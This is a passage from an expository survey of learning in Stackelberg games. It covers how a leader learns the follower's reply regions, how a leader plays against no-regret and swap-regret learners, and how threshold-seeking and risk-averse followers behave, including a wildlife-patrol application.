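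With more rows, the boundaries between reply regions are lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents. The algorithm of Bacchiocchi and colleagues works on one reply at a time. It starts by assuming that the reply is best everywhere, then tests each corner of the assumed region. If the follower plays a different reply near a corner, the algorithm uses several binary searches to find the missing boundary and removes the part of the region beyond it. Once every corner passes the test, the region is correct. After finding all the regions that matter, the algorithm has the leader commit to the best of their corners.

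The tests use mixtures slightly inside the region because several replies may tie at a corner, and the follower could play any of them. An earlier algorithm by Peng and colleagues (2019) tested the corners, so it worked only if the follower broke ties as it required. It also did not account for the number of digits in the leader's probabilities. Bacchiocchi and colleagues showed that, as a result, a binary search between badly chosen points can take exponentially many trials.

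Apart from logarithmic factors, their own algorithm needs at most about

|T|² × ( |S|⁷ L ln(1/ζ) + C(|S| + |T|, |S|) )

trials, where L is the number of bits in each payoff, ζ is the allowed probability of failure and C(|S| + |T|, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| items from |S| + |T|. This binomial term limits the number of corners the algorithm may have to test. For three rows and 100 replies it is 176,851, but for 50 rows and 50 replies it is the earlier figure of about 10²⁹. The number of trials is therefore polynomial if either player has a fixed number of strategies. In the worst case, as noted earlier, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth altogether.

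Learning is much easier when the leader observes payoffs instead of replies. Gan and colleagues consider a leader who can try any cell of the table and observe both players' payoffs with random noise, as in a simulator. She tries every cell repeatedly, estimates the payoffs to within ε, and computes a robust commitment for the estimated game with δ + 2ε in place of δ. She adds 2ε because the difference between two of the follower's estimated payoffs can be off by that much. If the observed payoffs lie between 0 and 1, about 2,100 trials of each cell in a ten-by-ten table are enough to estimate every payoff to within 0.05 with 99% probability.

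The same method finds a nearly optimal ordinary commitment if Δ is positive. But if the leader wants protection against errors of Δ or more, no fixed number of trials is enough for every game. For any number of trials, Gan and colleagues constructed a game in which she ends up at least ½ below the robust optimum with probability at least one third.

### A follower who learns

Followers may also learn from experience. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews programs that use past results to choose actions, such as sellers' pricing software. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned per round by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm makes this amount shrink towards zero as play continues, whatever the other player does.

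If the leader repeats the same mixture, any reasonable learner ends up playing a best reply, and she gets her Stackelberg payoff. She can sometimes do better by changing her behaviour over time. Consider this game:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | −1, −10 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −10 | −1, 10 | 1, 0 |

The follower plays Right only if the leader plays Top at least half the time, so the most she can get from a fixed commitment is 0. Suppose instead that the follower always plays the column that would have earned him the most so far, breaking ties in the leader's favor. She plays Top for 100 rounds, and he plays Left. Then she switches to Bottom. He keeps playing Left for ten more rounds, while it is still ahead, and then plays Right for the remaining 90. She gets 90 over the 200 rounds, or 0.45 per round.

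The follower ends with a total of 0, and no single column would have given him more, so he has no regret. Yet he would have earned 10 in each of the last 90 rounds by playing Middle instead of Right. Swap regret measures this kind of loss as the amount a learner would have gained by replacing one of his actions with another every time he used it. Hartline reports that some algorithms with vanishing regret let the leader beat her Stackelberg payoff, but that vanishing swap regret prevents this in the long run. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) draws the same distinction.

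Planning the best sequence of strategies is hard even if the leader knows the payoffs and the follower's algorithm. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, studied mean-based learners, which include many standard no-regret algorithms. These learners give little probability to any action whose total past payoff is far below another's. They showed that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the payoff from the best sequence of pure strategies, even if the method can use mixed strategies.

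The proof again uses independent sets. To earn from a vertex, the leader first plays an action that raises the past total of that vertex's column, then collects a payoff as long as the follower keeps playing that column. Each edge also has a column, and if she has used both ends of the edge, its past total exceeds that of the paying column and the follower switches to it. Her profit therefore depends on how large an independent set she can find.

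In a zero-sum game against a no-regret learner, the leader does not need to mix. Before each round she can work out the learner's current probabilities and play a pure best reply to them. This gives her at least the value of the game every round, and his no-regret guarantee means that no other sequence of plays can do much better. Mixing helps when the follower sees her strategy before he moves, which the learner does not.

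If the leader does not know the payoffs, a learner is also harder to study than a follower who responds only to her current mixture. A learner's behaviour depends on everything she has played, so moving him from one test mixture to another can take many rounds. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) reports that approximating the Stackelberg payoff can take exponentially many rounds against mean-based learners who do not forget quickly. According to Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, some games require exponentially many rounds against such learners but only polynomially many against learners without swap regret.

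### Followers with other aims

Some followers only want a payoff that is good enough. Bulinski and colleagues study a follower who maximises his chance of reaching a fixed threshold. One might expect him to be easier to steer, and earlier work conjectured that the leader never does worse against him. They disproved this with games like the following:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
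| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |

Against an ordinary follower, the leader gets 3.5 by mixing the rows evenly, which leads him to play Right. Suppose instead that he only wants a payoff of at least 1. Left always satisfies him, but Right fails whenever she plays Top, so he plays Left if she gives Top any probability. The most she can then get is 3, by always playing Bottom. The extra payoff of 2 that she used to attract him no longer matters. The conjecture does hold whenever the leader's original optimum is pure.

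Other followers dislike risk. The standard model already allows for this if payoffs measure how much a player values each outcome. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, treats a different case, in which some outside condition, such as the weather, is still unknown when both players choose. Each player averages over both players' random choices within each condition and then applies a risk measure to the results. One example is entropic utility,

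−(1/θ) ln Σₖ pₖ e^(−θgₖ),

where pₖ is the probability of condition k, gₖ is the player's average payoff in it, and a larger θ means more aversion to risk.

Such a follower may strictly prefer to mix. Suppose one hunting ground gives a poacher a payoff of 1 in dry weather and 0 in wet, the other does the reverse, and both kinds of weather are equally likely. With θ = 1, either ground alone is worth about 0.38 to him, but an even mixture is worth 0.5 because it averages 0.5 in either weather. This assumes that he cares only about his average payoff in each kind of weather, which is more plausible for a poacher who makes many trips than for one who makes a single trip.

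Sinha gives two assumptions under which the follower has exactly one best reply to every commitment, and this reply changes continuously with the leader's mixture. One assumption concerns the risk measure, and entropic utility satisfies it. The other requires the payoffs of the follower's tied actions to differ enough from one another across the outside conditions. This removes the sudden switches in the follower's reply that make mixed commitments unstable, and it makes the optimistic and pessimistic values equal. The reply uses at most as many actions as there are outside conditions.

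The leader's problem nevertheless becomes harder, because the follower's best reply may be any mixture of his pure replies, so she can no longer go through them one at a time. Sinha proved that it is NP-hard even to get within a certain fixed amount of the optimum, by a reduction from Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

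In experiments with wildlife data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, Sinha computed commitments with approximate methods. More risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the defender moved her patrols in response.
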